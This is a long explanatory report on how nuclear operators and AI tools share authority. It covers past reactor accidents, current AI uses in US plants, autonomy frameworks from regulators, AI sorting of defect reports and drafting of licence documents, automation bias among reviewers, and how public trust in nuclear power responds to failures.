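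Pressing a trip button on slight suspicion makes sense only if the trip is safe in every state the reactor can reach. At Chernobyl it was not, so engineers later changed the rods and other features of the remaining RBMK reactors.

At Davis-Besse, the supervisor held off on feed and bleed although the procedure called for it, and its cost influenced his decision. The case does not fit the table because he neither added nor removed protection. A manual control is of little use if the person in charge is reluctant to use it, even when everyone agrees about the state of the plant.

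When crews misunderstood the plant's condition, the cause was often an instrument that measured something other than what they needed to know. The light at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position, and the water-level gauge at Fukushima depended on water that had boiled away. Better instruments solve only part of the problem. At Davis-Besse, the operator looked at the old indicator even though the plant had the acoustic monitor that Three Mile Island had lacked.

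### What five famous cases leave out

These five cases cannot be used to estimate how often operators help or harm, because the result would mostly reflect how the cases were chosen. Investigators wrote about them because something had gone badly wrong, and three ended with a destroyed core.

Engineers can count how often automatic equipment has to act. The NRC assumed about ten trip demands a year for each reactor, or 800 a year for the roughly 80 reactors in the United States at the time of the Salem events. It had been using a failure probability of 3 in 100,000 demands, and estimated that the Salem events would roughly double this. No similar count exists of how often an operator noticed a wrong reading, left a working pump alone or started a failed one in time, and most of these actions leave no more than a line in a log.

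At Salem, the crew's quick action on 22 February prevented harm but also hid the breaker fault for four days. If the breakers had worked on 25 February, the earlier event would probably have remained on record as a routine manual trip, and a serious failure would have gone unrecorded.

Davis-Besse had also come close to a similar accident 18 months before Three Mile Island. On 24 September 1977 the plant lost feedwater, and a relief valve stuck open. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that for the first twenty minutes the plant and its operators behaved almost exactly as those at Three Mile Island later would. Then he realised what was happening and acted in time. The reactor had been at only 9% power, which also left the crew more room for error.

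An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox saw that the crew had cut back emergency injection while the reactor was still losing water. Early in 1978 he urged the company to warn other plants not to do this. The warning had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island when they did the same thing 13 months later.

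## What authority AI has in nuclear plants today

US nuclear plants now commonly use AI to find old records that might otherwise be overlooked. For example, a warning about cutting back emergency injection existed more than a year before the accident at Three Mile Island, but it never reached the operators who needed it. Other models look for sensors and machines that are starting to fail. People decide what to do with the results. The clearest case of software adjusting a reactor's power with the help of AI was at a university reactor that produced no electricity.

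### Searching records and drafting paperwork

In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), it is open to every US commercial plant that belongs to the industry groups involved. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two tools. The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions using NRC guides, industry standards and technical reports. The Operating Experience Assistant covers past events and what plants learned from them. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Atomic Canyon trained the underlying models on 53 million pages of nuclear documents instead of ordinary internet text.

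NIVA has competitors. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* article saying that nearly all of the 94 US reactors were offered AI in 2026 and that most accepted. The start-up Nuclearn claims to have more than 65 US partners for its search and paperwork tools. Employees at the utility Southern Nuclear have built their own AI agents with Microsoft's Copilot, and *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) counts thousands of documented uses in maintenance, operations and other work. These numbers show that the tools are widely used but don't measure how often their answers are right.

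A search tool has the least authority an AI system can have, but its answers still influence decisions. Adelard points out that an omission can be much harder to spot than a false statement. If an assistant finds nine relevant event reports and misses the tenth, the engineer sees nine useful reports and no sign that one is missing. Adelard thinks a tool that only retrieves documents may be fairly easy to justify, while one that summarises them may be much harder.

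### Watching for failing equipment

Constellation, which runs the largest US nuclear fleet, uses AI from Blue Wave AI Labs to detect sensor drift and plan fuel use. *Nuclear's comeback needs a two-way power exchange with AI*, a blog post by the consultancy Verdantix, reports that the AI flagged miscalibrated sensors at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania before they caused costly power reductions. Constellation was extending the pilot to its other plants. The post gives the savings but not the number of drifting sensors the AI missed, which would matter more for safety.

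Diagnostic software goes a step further and identifies a likely cause. Argonne National Laboratory has developed one such tool, PRO-AID. It had not reached a commercial plant when the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about it in April 2025, according to Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*. A senior nuclear engineer told the newspaper that if machines took over some lower-level tasks, a plant would not have to replace everyone who retired. That would save money, but it would also leave fewer people to notice a wrong diagnosis.

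### How far AI is from the controls

The *IEEE Spectrum* article that Slashdot quotes also says that AI doesn't "go anywhere near power plant operations". The statement is about two products, the language models from Nuclearn and Atomic Canyon, and is too broad for the whole US fleet. At Limerick, AI affects which sensors technicians recalibrate, and Southern Nuclear lists operations among the areas where its staff use AI. Still, in all of the commercial examples above, the AI systems inform people and don't operate plant equipment.

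An AI model can affect safety even if it has no access to the controls. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), gives an example in which an AI system analyzes turbine maintenance records and identifies work that the plant could skip. The turbine then has more unnecessary trips, each of which shuts down the reactor, so the protection system has to act more often.

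In a hypothetical example, a reactor that used to trip once every two years now trips once a year. If the protection system fails on 1 demand in 10,000, the expected rate of failed trips rises from one in 20,000 years to one in 10,000 years. The risk has doubled although nobody has changed the protection system, and a reviewer who looked only at safety equipment would not find the cause.

### Advice, control and protection

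The commercial tool that comes closest to advising a crew is a troubleshooting assistant for NIVA. Atomic Canyon was still developing the assistant in 2026 and aimed to start a pilot before the end of the year. An AI decision aid for the control room itself is still a proposal. The three regulators use such an aid as an example and note that no standard exists specifically for it. They would expect the plant's owner to start from existing standards for control rooms and safety software, identify where those don't fit an AI system, and address the remaining risks by other means.

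Researchers have gone as far as remotely controlling the power of PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes an experiment that linked the reactor to supercomputers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. The team calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod and sent them to the reactor to smooth out small fluctuations in power. They began with a conventional automatic loop, then made it more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The model ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. Nobody on site moved the rod by hand, and the reactor's safety systems could overrule the commands throughout.

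The experiment shows that remote adjustment is possible, but it covered only one auxiliary rod and small changes in power. It gives little evidence of how a model would handle a fault in a large plant, or how often it would be wrong. In a broader related project, Chatzidakis, the reactor's associate director, plans to train models on physics simulations and live data from PUR-1, and to test semi-autonomous control on PUR-1 and on a microreactor design called VSLIMM (Chatzidakis, 2026).

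AI for protection is only a possibility that regulators discuss. The joint paper mentions "AI-optimised control and protection algorithms" as a use where failure could be serious and people would have little chance to check the output first. The regulators know of no method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail, so an owner could not show that one meets a target like Sizewell B's 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The owner would have to rely on simpler equipment around it.

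### One recommendation under three frameworks

Regulators and their advisers have proposed several ways to classify AI by its authority. Suppose a model monitors the vibration and temperature of a feedwater pump, predicts that a bearing will fail within a day, and recommends lowering reactor power from 100% to 80%. An operator checks the pump's instruments, agrees, and lowers the power.

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (NUREG-2261, covering 2023 to 2027) would put this at Level 2, "Collaboration". At this level, an algorithm makes recommendations that could affect safety or control, and a person vets and carries them out. Small changes to the example move it up or down the scale. Adelard's levels follow nearly the same steps.

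| What the AI does | NRC level | Adelard level |
|---|---|---|
| Shows that the pump's vibration is rising | 1, Insight | Information |
| Recommends 80% power, and an operator decides | 2, Collaboration | Advice |
| Lowers the power itself within preset limits, while an operator supervises | 3, Operation | Limited control |
| Plans and carries out power changes with little or no supervision | 4, Fully Autonomous | Full autonomy |

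Some uses do not fit the NRC's levels exactly. The NRC reserves Level 1 for uses that would not affect safety or control, so a vibration display that operators rely on to protect the plant might belong at Level 2.

Level 0 means that a plant uses no AI. A conventional circuit that cuts power to 80% whenever a pump stops would be at Level 0, even though it acts without human approval. The NRC calls this automation because engineers wrote the rule. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. The levels therefore rank how much a plant relies on AI, not how much any machine can do without a person. They are only "notional". The NRC expects to scrutinize higher levels more closely, but the plan neither permits nor forbids any of them.

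The joint paper places each use on a chart with autonomy on one axis and the significance of a failure, which the levels leave out, on the other. The pump model is low on autonomy because an operator decides. The significance of its failure depends on what the plant relies on it for. If it misses the bad bearing, the pump stops, and the reactor may trip. Where the protection system is separate and can handle a lost pump, the failure mainly costs money. If the owner instead used such recommendations to keep the fuel within its limits, a missed recommendation could damage the core.

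The time available to respond can also move the example along the autonomy axis. For uses with serious consequences, the regulators distinguish between outputs that people can check before anyone acts on them and outputs that they can't check within a reasonable time. An operator with a day's warning can inspect the pump and call an engineer, but one with thirty seconds' warning would have to accept or reject the recommendation almost blindly. The operator's approval would then add little, even though the system would still be called advisory.

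Adelard would ask how the owner justifies the remaining risk, and describes three possible claims:

- The plant can tolerate any error the AI makes.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but other equipment or people would prevent it.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but it prevents or reduces more serious ones.

An owner might make the first claim for the pump if every power level the model can recommend is safe and the protection system can handle a missed warning. British law also requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, so the owner would have to show that the model is better than an ordinary vibration alarm. The regulators' joint paper likewise advises using the simplest technology that does the job.

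In all three schemes, an operator who approves the reduction is a human in the loop. Adelard calls this "the most realistic case" for AI in nuclear settings, but would keep a human in command for more critical uses or for the first months of a new system. It also warns that human approval may not suit rapid decisions or large volumes of data. The recommendation therefore suits slow problems such as a worn bearing, but does not offer a way to use AI in the first seconds of an accident.

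This view is a judgement about what engineers can justify, and it doesn't establish that operators would catch the errors. Adelard doubts that they will always have the time and knowledge, particularly if an owner buys AI to get more work done or employ less skilled staff. The regulators worry that operators will trust AI blindly or second-guess it needlessly. They add that today's operators trust their instruments for good reason, because the instruments are predictable and their faults are usually easy to see.

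### Existing rules and a new name

None of these frameworks is binding. The joint paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and a use of AI that one of the three regulators accepts may not satisfy the others. The ordinary rules for software, operators and safety equipment govern what a US plant may do with AI.

The NRC reviewed those rules in October 2024, including more than 500 regulatory guides, and found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas needed clarification. One such area is control rooms, where the guides assume a human crew and explain how to keep the air clean and radiation low enough for people to work there during an accident. Nuclear Engineering International reports that guidance for a fully autonomous plant might focus on protecting the equipment instead.

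The NRC's web page on AI, updated in November 2026, mostly uses "super intelligence" or "SI" where older documents use "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Both terms refer to the same technology, including ordinary machine learning, so the new name doesn't imply that any plant has a system more intelligent than its operators. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reported in September 2026 that the agency would publish a revised strategy within months.

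### Smaller crews and distant control rooms

The strongest pressure to give AI more authority comes from microreactors, which produce a few megawatts and could power a remote town or military base. If each of the four licensed operators on a US shift costs $100 an hour, the crew costs 40 cents per megawatt-hour at a 1,000 MW plant. At a 5 MW microreactor, the same crew would cost $80 per megawatt-hour, which is more than the $50 assumed earlier for the price of the electricity.

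Running many reactors from one control room would spread that cost. In Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*, Chatzidakis suggests that staff hundreds or thousands of miles away could monitor several reactors at once. With ten microreactors per crew, the cost in the example falls to $8 per megawatt-hour. Industry is interested. The chief engineer of Westinghouse's eVinci microreactor spoke at the NRC's 2026 conference in *Me, Myself, and AI*, a session on how AI supports remote and autonomous operation.

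A shared remote crew faces problems that an on-site crew doesn't. Attackers might interfere with its connection to the reactors, so Purdue's researchers have also tested how well machine-learning models can tell a cyber-attack from normal operation. The three regulators warn that using the same AI system at several sites could create a common cause of failure. Ten reactors with identical models might all mishandle the same grid disturbance, leaving one crew to attend to all ten at once.

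Staffing rules would also have to change. In October 2024 the NRC proposed Part 53, a licensing framework for new reactor types. The proposal distinguished plants that need operators to act in an accident from plants that don't. Operators at the second kind would work under a general licence instead of each needing one from the NRC. This would make staffing cheaper, but actions at the controls would be less closely tied to a named person who had been individually examined.

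Developers argue that these uses of AI can be safe because separate safety systems can always override the AI. Chris Ritter, who heads scientific computing and AI at Idaho National Laboratory, said of the PUR-1 experiment that the system analyses, predicts and adjusts, but "the reactor's own safety controls always have the final say". If the AI adjusts the power wrongly, a separate protection system shuts the reactor down, and the plant loses some electricity production. The argument is stronger for small reactors because they produce less decay heat. A 5 MW plant that makes 15 MW of heat has about a two-hundredth of the decay heat of a reactor that makes 3,000 MW, at the same time after shutdown, so passive cooling can remove it much more easily.

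This argument works well for AI errors that the protection system can detect and correct. It depends on the protection system staying separate from the AI, the AI not triggering it so often that its rare failures begin to matter, and passive cooling working as designed. Ritter was also speaking only about "this experiment", in which the researchers could fall back on a conventional safety system.

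Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects to the direction of these plans. She told 404 Media that using AI to generate safety analysis while aiming to keep human intervention below 5% in normal operation shows an effort to move away from having humans in the loop. In her view, this is unheard of in other safety-critical fields, which usually require meaningful human control.

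A developer could answer that people who rarely intervene may still be able to do so. Operators of today's plants also leave the automatic trip alone, but they can trip the reactor themselves. However, the people in Khlaaf's example would lose much of the everyday practice that Bainbridge thought operators needed for emergencies. A plant that aimed for so little intervention would have to replace that practice with simulator training and show that its staff could still diagnose a fault. Official plans also differ on how involved people should be. Idaho National Laboratory describes the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme for using AI in energy research and nuclear power, as having "human-in-the-loop workflows".

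### China's plan for the whole life of a reactor

In July 2026, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a more ambitious proposal, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES), at a conference in Shanghai. Zaremba (2026), in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, describes it as a five-layer AI system meant to control reactors from design through decommissioning.

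In a typical accelerator-driven reactor, the core cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. A particle accelerator fires protons at a target, which releases the extra neutrons the core needs. Switching off the beam stops the chain reaction without dropping control rods. This would make a wrong power adjustment easier to stop, but the plant would still have to remove the decay heat.

Zaremba mainly objects that opaque AI models conflict with the transparency that nuclear safety requires. How much this matters depends on the stage of the plant's life cycle. Engineers have months to check a core design that an AI suggests, and can test it with conventional physics codes. They could not check each adjustment this way if an AI controlled the beam from second to second. A single label for the whole life cycle covers uses from almost every rung of the ladder, so each use needs its own justification,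 and announcing a plan is not evidence that any of them works in an operating plant.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Adelard takes its three forms of human oversight from the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Article 14 of the act requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The act makes no general exception for nuclear power, so a model that helped protect a reactor would probably fall under Article 14, while a tool for searching documents probably would not. The duties for such safety components apply from 2 December 2027, after a postponement in 2026.

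Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. This is simple for the pump model, because the operator can ignore the recommendation or switch the model off. It would be harder for AI inside a protection system, because nuclear rules require a protective action to run to completion once it has started. An owner could avoid the conflict by giving operators a switch that disconnects the AI but leaves a conventional protection system controlling the trip.

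## Human review of AI-sorted reports and AI-drafted licence documents

AI that sorts workers' defect reports or drafts the documents a company needs for a licence can affect safety by influencing what people read, repair or approve.

### Why paperwork can be a safety decision

US plants have to find and correct faults promptly, and each runs a corrective action programme to do so. A worker who notices a problem files a condition report, and a team from several departments decides how serious it is and who should deal with it. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *CAP Intelligent Advisor* describes reports on anything from a cracked sidewalk to a potentially unsafe condition. A typical plant may receive 10,000 or more reports a year.

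A report's rank affects how soon staff repair the fault and how thoroughly they investigate its cause. At Salem, where no AI was involved, people wrongly classified the work on the trip breakers as unrelated to safety.

Corrective action programmes can also fail as a whole. After an incident in February 2021 at a US government research reactor in Maryland, the reactor's programme turned out to be ineffective and poorly implemented. Because of this failure, staff had come to see the programme as a paperwork exercise at best, according to a presentation by NCNR (2023), the centre that runs the reactor.

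Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, argue that the purpose of writing licence documents is to make sure the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control them. Britain's safety principles for nuclear sites likewise require owners to demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards". On this view, even a fully accurate document fails if nobody at the company can explain why the plant is safe.

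### One defect report and an AI sorter

Sorting reports by hand takes skilled staff a lot of time. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* mentions reports about broken office chairs and broken piping. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Manual Incident Report Review by 60%*, by Jensen Hughes, an engineering consultancy developing software to sort reports, explains that an engineer must check every report for a failure of high safety significance. Idaho National Laboratory has also built sorting software, called MIRACLE.

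The following example is invented. A technician tests a reactor trip breaker and writes: "Slow to open on first try. Cleaned, retested, OK."

1. The note enters the plant's database with the breaker's equipment number.
2. A model trained on how staff ranked earlier reports processes the wording. Most past notes that ended in "retested, OK" described minor problems, so the model ranks this one as routine maintenance, with a confidence value of 0.97.
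3. The plant has set a limit of 0.95. Below it, a report goes to the screening team. Above it, the software files the report and sends it straight to the maintenance department.
4. A maintenance planner finds the note among 60 other low-priority jobs. The breaker works again, so the planner schedules a routine service for the next refuelling.
5. An engineer on the screening team knows that the same type of latch has stuck at another plant, but never sees the note. Nobody tests the second breaker.

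If the confidence value had been 0.90, the engineer would have read the note the next morning. This arrangement uses people's knowledge only where the model's confidence is low, and a model can be wrong with high confidence. It also repeats old mistakes. If staff had always ranked slow breakers too low, the training data would have that rank as the correct answer.

When the screening team stops seeing routine reports, it also loses the chance to notice patterns across them. Three notes about slow breakers in one month might alarm an engineer who would ignore any one of them. Software can search for such patterns across years of reports, probably better than a committee can, but only if someone has designed it to.

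Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk* argues for sorting reports by software because delay is also dangerous. This is a fair argument, since a fault goes unrepaired while the report describing it waits behind 300 trivial ones. The company assumes about 40 reports a day, 15 minutes to screen each by hand, and software that handles half of them. That would save about 1,800 hours a year, some of which engineers could spend on serious reports.

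### What 99.95% accuracy leaves open

*Why We Invested in Nuclearn*, by the investor SJF Ventures, reports that two of Nuclearn's tools automated 87% of more than 38,000 condition reports in one case, saving more than 5,600 hours of engineers' time "while maintaining 99.95% accuracy in regulatory-critical decision support". One tool sorts reports and sends them to the right people. The other evaluates them under the Maintenance Rule, an NRC regulation that requires plants to check whether their maintenance keeps important equipment working.

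SJF does not name the plant or define accuracy. Its figures imply that software handled about 33,000 reports and saved about ten minutes on each, while people still dealt with about 5,000. If the claimed accuracy applies to all the automated reports, the software would have put about 17 in the wrong category.

Seventeen errors could be trivial or serious, depending on whether the software ranked minor faults as urgent or serious faults as minor. Ranking a report about an office chair as urgent wastes an hour. Suppose that 330 of the 33,000 reports, or 1%, describe serious faults. Software that called every report minor would be 99% accurate but would miss every serious fault. If all 17 errors were serious faults ranked as minor, software with 99.95% accuracy would have missed about 5% of the serious faults. A plant therefore needs to know what share of serious reports the software misses,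 which can't be calculated from the overall accuracy alone.

Measuring accuracy also requires someone to establish the right answer. If engineers no longer read most reports, the accuracy figure must come from a sample they did read or from a comparison with earlier human rankings. In a comparison with earlier rankings, the software's mistakes count as successes if staff made the same ones.

### Drafting in a day, checking in weeks

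A May 2025 executive order gave the NRC 18 months to reach final decisions on applications for new reactors. Trey Lauderdale, who runs Atomic Canyon, said in Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) that the regulator and the industry would need a lot of help to meet such deadlines and AI would play a key role.

The US Energy Department has since reported a demonstration with Microsoft and the company Everstar in which AI produced a 208-page licensing document in a day. How useful this is depends on how experts review the document. If each page contains ten factual claims and an expert needs three minutes to find the source of each claim and check it, reviewing the whole document would take 104 hours, or 13 eight-hour days. An expert who reads it in one such day has a little over two minutes a page. Both could be called expert review, but the faster one would mostly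 catch errors that an expert can notice without checking the sources.

Guerra and Khlaaf warn that a language model can produce text that seems to comply with the regulations but contains subtle mistakes, omissions or misread dose limits. They think reviewing it carefully enough to counteract automation bias would probably take longer than writing the document without AI. They also object to an example in Microsoft's proposal, in which a user asks the model to describe a diagram from a plant's licence renewal application, because they think someone who needs that explained isn't qualified to work on the application.

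Some of their evidence is dated or comes from other fields. They cite a test of factual questions on which models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored below 50%, but it used 2024 models without document retrieval, which current licensing tools have. Their evidence that AI can slow work comes from an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025. A 2025 NASA literature review they cite is more relevant. It found no substantiated evidence that language models can properly write the arguments in a safety case, and no studies of how automation affects the people who supervise such work.

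Their argument about understanding would still hold if AI models were much better. Writing a chapter on emergency cooling requires an engineer to work out why the pumps are large enough. If the engineer only approves a flawless AI draft, they may never do this, and would be less prepared when a pump behaves differently from the text.

Developers have not answered this critique directly, but they have described safeguards that address parts of it. Four months before the critique, Microsoft's Nelli Babayan said in Axios' *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear-AI script* (2025) that the company's licensing tool is "created for human refinement" and that people can edit every section. Atomic Canyon (2026) promises citations to source records within each answer. NuScale Power (2026), which develops small reactors, quotes Nuclearn's co-founder Jerrold Vincent on keeping "complete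 traceability back to the original controlled source". Lauderdale expects that people will still be needed for decisions about running reactors, according to *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of the *IEEE Spectrum* article.

These replies address accuracy better than understanding. A reviewer can follow a citation to confirm a number without knowing whether the number matters. But a developer could fairly point out that companies already reuse text from earlier applications and hire consultants to write new chapters, so a human author does not guarantee that the plant's owner understands the document.

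In *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) at two US national laboratories propose that, beyond drafting documents, the applicant's AI agents exchange questions and answers directly with the regulator's, in a format that leaves a permanent record. People would set the aims and make the final safety decisions. The researchers cite NuScale, which spent more than $500 million on one application and faced about 4,000 requests for information.

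| Arrangement | Projected cost | Projected time |
|---|---|---|
| Review as now | $89 million | 42 months |
| Each side uses its own AI agents | $54–74 million | 21 months |
| The agents also communicate with each other | $21–44 million | 15 months |

These are projections, based on an analysis of 1,236 NRC documents and a pilot system. Only the last arrangement would meet the 18-month limit, and the two camps disagree most about it. Dave and colleagues treat the questions between regulator and applicant largely as friction. For Guerra and Khlaaf, the purpose of licensing is to reason about the plant's risks, and answering a hard question is one way a company discovers that it hasn't understood its own design. Some of NuScale's 4,000 requests were probably clerical and others substantive, and the savings would be safest on the clerical ones.

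### How slow review wears down

A licence review takes months, so reviewers don't face the time pressure that makes people rely on a machine in an emergency. Stein accepts that the longer timeline helps, as do the several layers of review and the duty to justify decisions in writing. He also values AI's speed and consistency, but he worries about how much reviewers will rely on the AI after it has been right for a year or two.

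Reviewers get used to the AI and start to treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a document has no problems. Because they no longer do routine checks themselves, they also gradually lose the skill to notice when the AI has done one badly. A test on the day the AI enters service would not show either effect.

Sharing responsibility can also lead reviewers to rely on each other to catch errors. Suppose three reviewers check an AI-drafted chapter, and each independently misses 1 error in 10. Only 1 error in 1,000 gets past all three. If the second and third assume that the first has checked and so miss 9 in 10, about 1 in 12 gets through, even though all three have still signed the file.

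Stein acknowledges that direct evidence is scarce because AI-assisted review in nuclear regulation is still new. He extends findings from medicine, aviation and the military to this slower kind of work, where nobody has yet measured the size of the effects. He also notes that the NRC's human factors guidance covers the automation that plants use, and proposes that regulators apply the same discipline to their own reviews. That discipline would matter more under a fixed deadline. Stein warns that a formal duty to check independently won't be enough if disagreeing with the AI brings reviewers schedule pressure or friction with managers.

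### What each safeguard costs and catches

Stein proposes most of the following safeguards for safety reviews, and plants could adapt them to defect reports. The costs are estimates based on the examples above.

| Safeguard | Cost | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert judges before seeing the AI's output | Nearly the full time of a manual review | Errors that a reviewer would accept after reading the AI's answer | Errors in anything not selected for this treatment |
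| Organisers plant known errors | Expert time to write plausible errors and remove them afterwards | Reviewers who have stopped checking | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| People check a random 5% of sorted reports | About 275 hours for 33,000 reports | A sorter with a high error rate | About 95% of the individual errors |
| Reviewers trace each claim to its source | About 104 hours for 208 pages | Invented or misquoted facts | Omissions, and sources that are themselves wrong |
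| Staff work without AI one month in twelve | About 150 hours a year on Nuclearn's estimate | Fading skills | Errors made in the other eleven months |

Stein would reserve independent judgement for findings that matter to safety, because using it everywhere would cancel the savings. This works for a licence document, where experts know in advance which chapters matter, but it works badly for sorted reports. The sorting is meant to identify which reports matter, so the breaker note would never have qualified for independent judgement.

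Random sampling has a similar limit. If 33 of 33,000 reports are misplaced, a 5% sample will contain one or two of them on average, and has an 18% chance of containing none. Choosing reports by risk is more efficient, and NRC guidance already tells inspectors to use risk information when they select corrective action records to examine. A plant could have an engineer read every report on protection equipment, whatever rank the software gave it. Reading 1,000 such reports at ten minutes each would take about 170 hours. The engineer would see the breaker note as long as the technician had entered the right equipment number.

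Planted errors can also provide an estimate of how many real errors remain. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors, they are catching about 75%. If they also find six real errors in the same document, it probably contained eight, so two remain. This estimate is too low if the AI's own errors are harder to spot than the planted ones, which is likely when a person invents the planted errors quickly. Repeating the exercise every few months would still be useful, because Stein regards a falling detection rate as a possible early sign that reviewers rely too much on the AI.

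None of these measures tests whether the people who sign a document understand it. Bloomfield proposes a Personal Understanding Statement, in which each participant sets out what they understand about the system, its risks and the remaining doubts, so that others can challenge it. Writing one would take each person a few hours, but an AI could draft it. Someone who didn't understand the system would find it harder to satisfy a colleague asking questions face to face.

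## How one visible failure affects public trust in nuclear power

People outside the industry usually don't hear about a misfiled defect report or a mistake in a licence document. If the error leads to a failure that makes the news, people who have never seen the plant will judge it, and they may judge every other plant too. Polls taken around three large accidents show this effect, but it varies widely between countries and often fades. The evidence on how AI errors affect public trust is much thinner and comes from outside the nuclear industry.

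### From one plant to every plant

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) gives the best-known account of why events that experts consider minor sometimes provoke large public reactions. In its model, news of an event, such as a reactor failure, passes along a chain of people, each of whom strengthens some parts of the message and weakens others.

1. People outside the plant learn of the failure. Hardly any of them experience it directly, so they depend on the news, officials and friends.
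2. They ask what it reveals about the risk, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small reactor accident can cause a great deal if people conclude that the experts don't understand the risk or can't control it.
3. Journalists, agencies, campaigners and scientists repeat and interpret the story. Concern tends to grow with the amount of coverage, open disagreement between experts, dramatic details and associations such as mushroom clouds.
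4. People apply their conclusion to other plants, and their reactions have costs of their own. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest phases of operation.

The same process can make people worry too little, as they do about radon gas in their homes. Kasperson and colleagues refused to divide risk into a true part and a part distorted by society, since a ruined company or a cancelled programme is a real loss. They called their framework "fledgling" and did not claim it could predict which events would cause alarm. This is a serious limitation, because a framework that fits both strong and weak reactions is hard to prove wrong.

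Parts of the chain have been easier to test than the whole. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) gave people invented news stories about a hazard. Readers rated the risk higher when the story described a distrustful, contentious public meeting, even though the risk information was the same. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment in which people passed a message about a controversial topic from person to person, and the risk it described grew in the retelling.

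The evidence that news coverage itself increases opposition is less clear. The sociologist Alan Mazur, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1994), wrote that opposition to risky technologies "rises and falls with the volume of reporting". But worse accidents get more coverage, so some of the opposition may be a response to the accident itself.

### Why trust is easier to lose than to win

The psychologist Paul Slovic, one of Kasperson's co-authors, studied the second step using a fictitious nuclear plant. According to the archive record of his survey, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998), participants read 45 hypothetical news events and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management. They had to treat each event as if it were the only one.

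In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993), about a hundred students rated on a seven-point scale how news about a nuclear plant would affect their trust. Bad news, such as a cover-up of a safety problem, had a much stronger effect than good news, such as a year without reported problems. The only item that raised trust substantially was an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal authority to shut the plant down.

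Slovic gave several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. Failures happen at a particular time and place, so they are easier to notice than safe operation, which is mostly an absence of events. People also find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Once people distrust a plant's managers, they avoid contact with them or interpret their actions in a way that confirms the distrust. Slovic saw conflicts over risk as a side effect of a democracy in which many people can question experts, rather than as a result of public ignorance.

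The study measured how students expected to feel about a hypothetical plant, so it cannot show how long distrust lasts. The comparison may also exaggerate the asymmetry, because a cover-up is more definite information than a year without incidents. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon later studied genetically modified food in Britain and found that the effect of news depended partly on what people already thought of the technology.

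Public trust falls faster than it recovers, which matters more to an industry than to a single plant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each reactor has a failure that makes national news once in 1,000 years, that such a failure lowers public support by 10 points, and that each quiet year restores one point. A plant judged only on its own record would regain the lost support in ten years, probably centuries before its next failure. If people judge the 94 US reactors together, the next failure comes after about eleven years on average, when support has only just recovered.

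### Three Mile Island: a sharp fall and a partial recovery

The best record of opinion around Three Mile Island is a series of Harris polls that asked Americans whether they supported or opposed building more nuclear plants in the United States. According to Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, supporters led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by one point shortly afterwards. The lead was back to 19 points by August 1979, disappeared when the presidential commission published its report that autumn, and stood at 12 points in January 1980. The second dip came without a new accident, as we would expect if news coverage drives opinion.

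People treated the accident as a signal. In three early national polls, 50% to 75% of respondents, depending on the wording, rejected the idea that it was a freak event. Yet the share who called nuclear plants "not so safe" was only two percentage points higher the week after the accident than in October 1978. The accident may have confirmed doubts that many people already had, while supporters could point out that nobody had been hurt.

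The wording of a poll question could affect answers more than the accident did. Across twelve questions that linked new plants to a statement about safety, opposition varied by 40 points depending on how reassuring the question was. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* reports similarly mixed results from another pollster. After the accident, 42% of Americans felt less inclined to support nuclear power, the same share said it made no difference, and only 23% wanted all plants closed.

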